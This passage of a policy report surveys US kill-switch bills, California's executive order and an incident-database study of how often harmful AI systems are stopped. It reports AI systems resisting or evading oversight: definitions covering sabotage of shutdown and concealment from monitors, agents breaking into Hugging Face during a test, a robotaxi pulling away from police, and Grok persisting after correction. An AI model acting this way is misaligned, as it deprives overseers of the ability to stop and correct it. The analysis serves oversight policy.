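The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July. It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. Each would need the technical capability to do four things:

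- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident". The term includes sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and unintended system conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also covers a system concealing its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursuing a goal nobody intended.

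Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out the order itself, and that the department would have no direct access to its servers. The developer would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors could then check. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A developer could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. Like the retailer's rule, the bill requires the system to be stopped before any dispute is settled. A court could also review the order later. Apart from these appeals, the bill has no procedure for lifting an order once the danger is over.

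The definition of an incident may have a loophole, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so a developer could argue that the best-known incident of 2026 would not have counted. The government could answer that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a structured test. This dispute could arise when the secretary needs to act quickly.

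Supporters expect the bill to help the industry. One of them argues, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. If so, developers would have a reason to build the capability without a law, though they might still not test it.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the developer decide whether to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to pass it on 16 September by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed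 a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

Paul's objection has less force against the House bill, whose financial thresholds exclude nearly all medical software. But a prescription tool may depend on a model the bill covers, and shutting down that model would stop the tool too. The bill partly addresses this by directing the department to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

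The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to the retailer's situation because it concerns the organisations where agents work, while the other proposals mainly address the companies that develop models. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the bill, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, seeks national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. A retailer that already had a complete list of its agents would find such standards much easier to meet.

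Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further and ban some systems altogether. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* describes a ban that includes programs that can subvert shutdown commands. The ban would be hard to apply to agents, because whether a program can subvert a shutdown depends partly on its permissions. The retailer's deployment agent, for example, could do so only if someone gave it write access to the flag.

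None of these bills had become law by the autumn of 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. More proposals followed in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The article objects that applying this standard takes judgement, so whoever held the power would have to interpret it under pressure. The House bill's thresholds of 10 deaths or $100 million are measurable, but they allow a great deal of harm before the trigger applies. The retailer's rule of five matching duplicates within ten minutes is measurable and applies early, but such a rule is much easier to write for one kind of payment than for every possible catastrophe.

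### California's order

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut down the training of a model, the model itself, and every version of it under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he signed an executive order that reopened the question of whether to require a shutdown capability.

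California's executive order told two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. It does not itself impose a kill switch, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* adds that experts were to consider whether a mandatory switch was technically feasible, whether it would be effective, and whether independent reviewers should verify its effectiveness on an ongoing basis. Ongoing verification would be more demanding than anything in the House bill, which provides for inspections only after an order. A switch may fail the first time a developer uses it in earnest, as Cloudflare's did when its engineers first applied it to a particular type of rule.

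The state published its recommendations on 18 November. According to Bureau of AI, they include independent testing throughout a model's development and use, verified plans for containing risks, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They are not yet binding, but the governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature from January to put them into effect. The order and the recommendations concern the developers of the most powerful models. A retailer that uses such a model would have no new duty, but it could lose access to the model at short notice.

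### Rules on what a system may ask for

None of these laws and proposals appears to restrict a system's requests for more autonomy. The closest provision is in the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives "altering operational rules or safety restrictions without the authorization" of the developer or operator as an example of a loss of control. The refund agent would be doing something similar if it raised its own limit to £200, although the retailer is far too small for the bill to apply. But the agent uses the £200 panel to ask for authorisation, and the change is authorised once a manager presses "accept". The bill does not address whether the agent should have asked her during an incident.

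State laws on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to for company, contain a closer parallel. Perez reports that Georgia, Connecticut and Washington bar operators from saying anything meant to talk a user out of taking a break. Like the retailer's rule, these bans limit what a system may tell people when they want to use it less. They leave the user free to continue and don't require the operator to end the conversation.

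The PAUSE Act, a California bill that failed, would have required a chatbot to stop conversing with a user who showed credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could not have resumed until a human moderator had reviewed the case. During the pause, the operator could not have described it to the user as a punishment.

These rules are weak support for suppressing a business proposal, because they protect people in distress, who may be much easier to influence than a refund clerk. They do show that legislators have been willing to regulate what a system may say about being stopped. The retailer can adopt, soften or drop a suppression policy without breaking any of the laws in Perez's survey.

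### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a non-profit maintains. Its May 2026 edition listed 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his categories, classified the other 1,400, and removed 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

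In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system. Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping centre ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The centre took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop. This strict definition suits a study of interruption, although it means the 80% includes cases where someone acted too late to prevent the harm.

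The other 241 incidents ended in several ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, in real time | 32 | 13% |

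Perez calls the last row kill switches "in the strict sense" and concludes that institutions stop harmful AI far more often than switches do. But the retailer's switch would probably belong in the first row, because the head of operations decides to stop the agents and the software carries out the decision. The first row also includes Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts, and somebody presumably had to turn Tay off by technical means. The 32 cases therefore show how often a built-in cut-off stopped the system, but they are poor evidence about whether a company needs a switch.

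### Missing stops and unused ones

For each incident without a stop, Perez asked whether one had been possible. He found no case in which stopping was impossible even in principle. In 340 cases a stop was available and nobody used it. In another 506 a stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional power to require it. In the remaining 126 the technology was missing.

The pattern changes with the system's autonomy. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. For each group, subtracting the missing stops from his total gives the number of stops that were available but unused.

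| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces output only | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system had no available stop, the missing element was technical. Perez takes this as evidence that the capacity to stop such systems often doesn't exist. If so, businesses have a reason to spend money on gateways and credential services before writing rules about who may use them.

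However, only six of those 30 cases involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots, which often lacked technology such as a sensor that could recognise a hazard in time. A refund agent doesn't need new technology of this kind, because a payment system can already reject its requests.

But the table also shows that in 47 of the 82 incidents in which an agentic system was not stopped, a stop was available and nobody used it. That is 57%, compared with 26% for systems that only produce output. This fits the history of the escalator at Davis station and of pilots who continue unstable approaches, and it is a reason to work on authority, alerts and practice as well as technology. The two findings are compatible, since an organisation can lack a stop for one agent and fail to use the one it has for another.

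People nevertheless stopped agentic systems most often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that only produce output. The difference remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm. People may be warier of autonomous systems, or those systems may be more dangerous, but his data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Resistance to being stopped was very rare, and Perez identified only two cases. In 2022 a driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. In neither case was the system clearly defending itself. But the median incident in the database dates from 2024, so half of the incidents happened when few companies had agents that could act for long without supervision. The record therefore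 can't show how common resistance will be among newer agents.

### How far to trust the figures

Perez had two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the incidents without seeing each other's answers. He resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had registered before applying it to the full set, and decided the disputed cases about agents and physical harm himself.

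The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, because two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 63% of cases. For feasibility, kappa was only 0.32. Perez notes that kappa can look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

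The estimate that 80% of incidents had no stop is more reliable than the explanations for it. If Perez had resolved the contested cases the other way, the estimate would have risen to about 86%. His main findings also hold among the incidents on which both models agreed. But both models can make the same mistake, and when he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five.

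The contrast between missing authority and missing technology needs more caution, because Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on it and one of his rules strongly affects the result. He classified harms from AI-made content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as gaps in the law, although he accepts that no one can reliably screen such content in advance. Treating that as a technical problem would move many cases from missing authority to missing technology. The comparison between unused and missing stops for agents depends on the feasibility judgements, where agreement was weakest, and on the classification of autonomy, which Perez describes as less reliable than the finding about what stopped the system. The figures of 47 and 35 are weak evidence on their own.

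A catalogue of harms also undercounts successful stops. If the clerk had stopped the refund agent at 13:10, after ten minutes of duplicates, the retailer would have corrected about 60 payments and no journalist would have written about it. The effect can be large. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems malfunction and people stop half of them in time. If the catalogue includes 80% of the unstopped failures but only 20% of the stopped ones, it will contain 400 incidents without a stop and 100 with one. Stops will then appear in only 20% of the recorded incidents, although people stopped 50% of the malfunctioning systems.

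Those reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The database accepts near harms, so it includes some successful stops, but it doesn't label them consistently enough for anyone to count them. Perez's 80% is therefore a figure for harms that became public, not the probability that a company will fail to stop its own agents.

A better estimate would require organisations to record the stops that worked, including false alarms. New reporting duties may supply some of this information. Bureau of AI says that an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would broaden incident reporting and add civil penalties for near misses. If companies were penalised after stopping a system in time and reporting it, they would have less reason to report successful stops. A penalty for failing to report would avoid this. The retailer can start with its own log, which should record the afternoon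 when a clerk stopped one agent after ten minutes as carefully as the Tuesday when the head of operations had to stop all 40.
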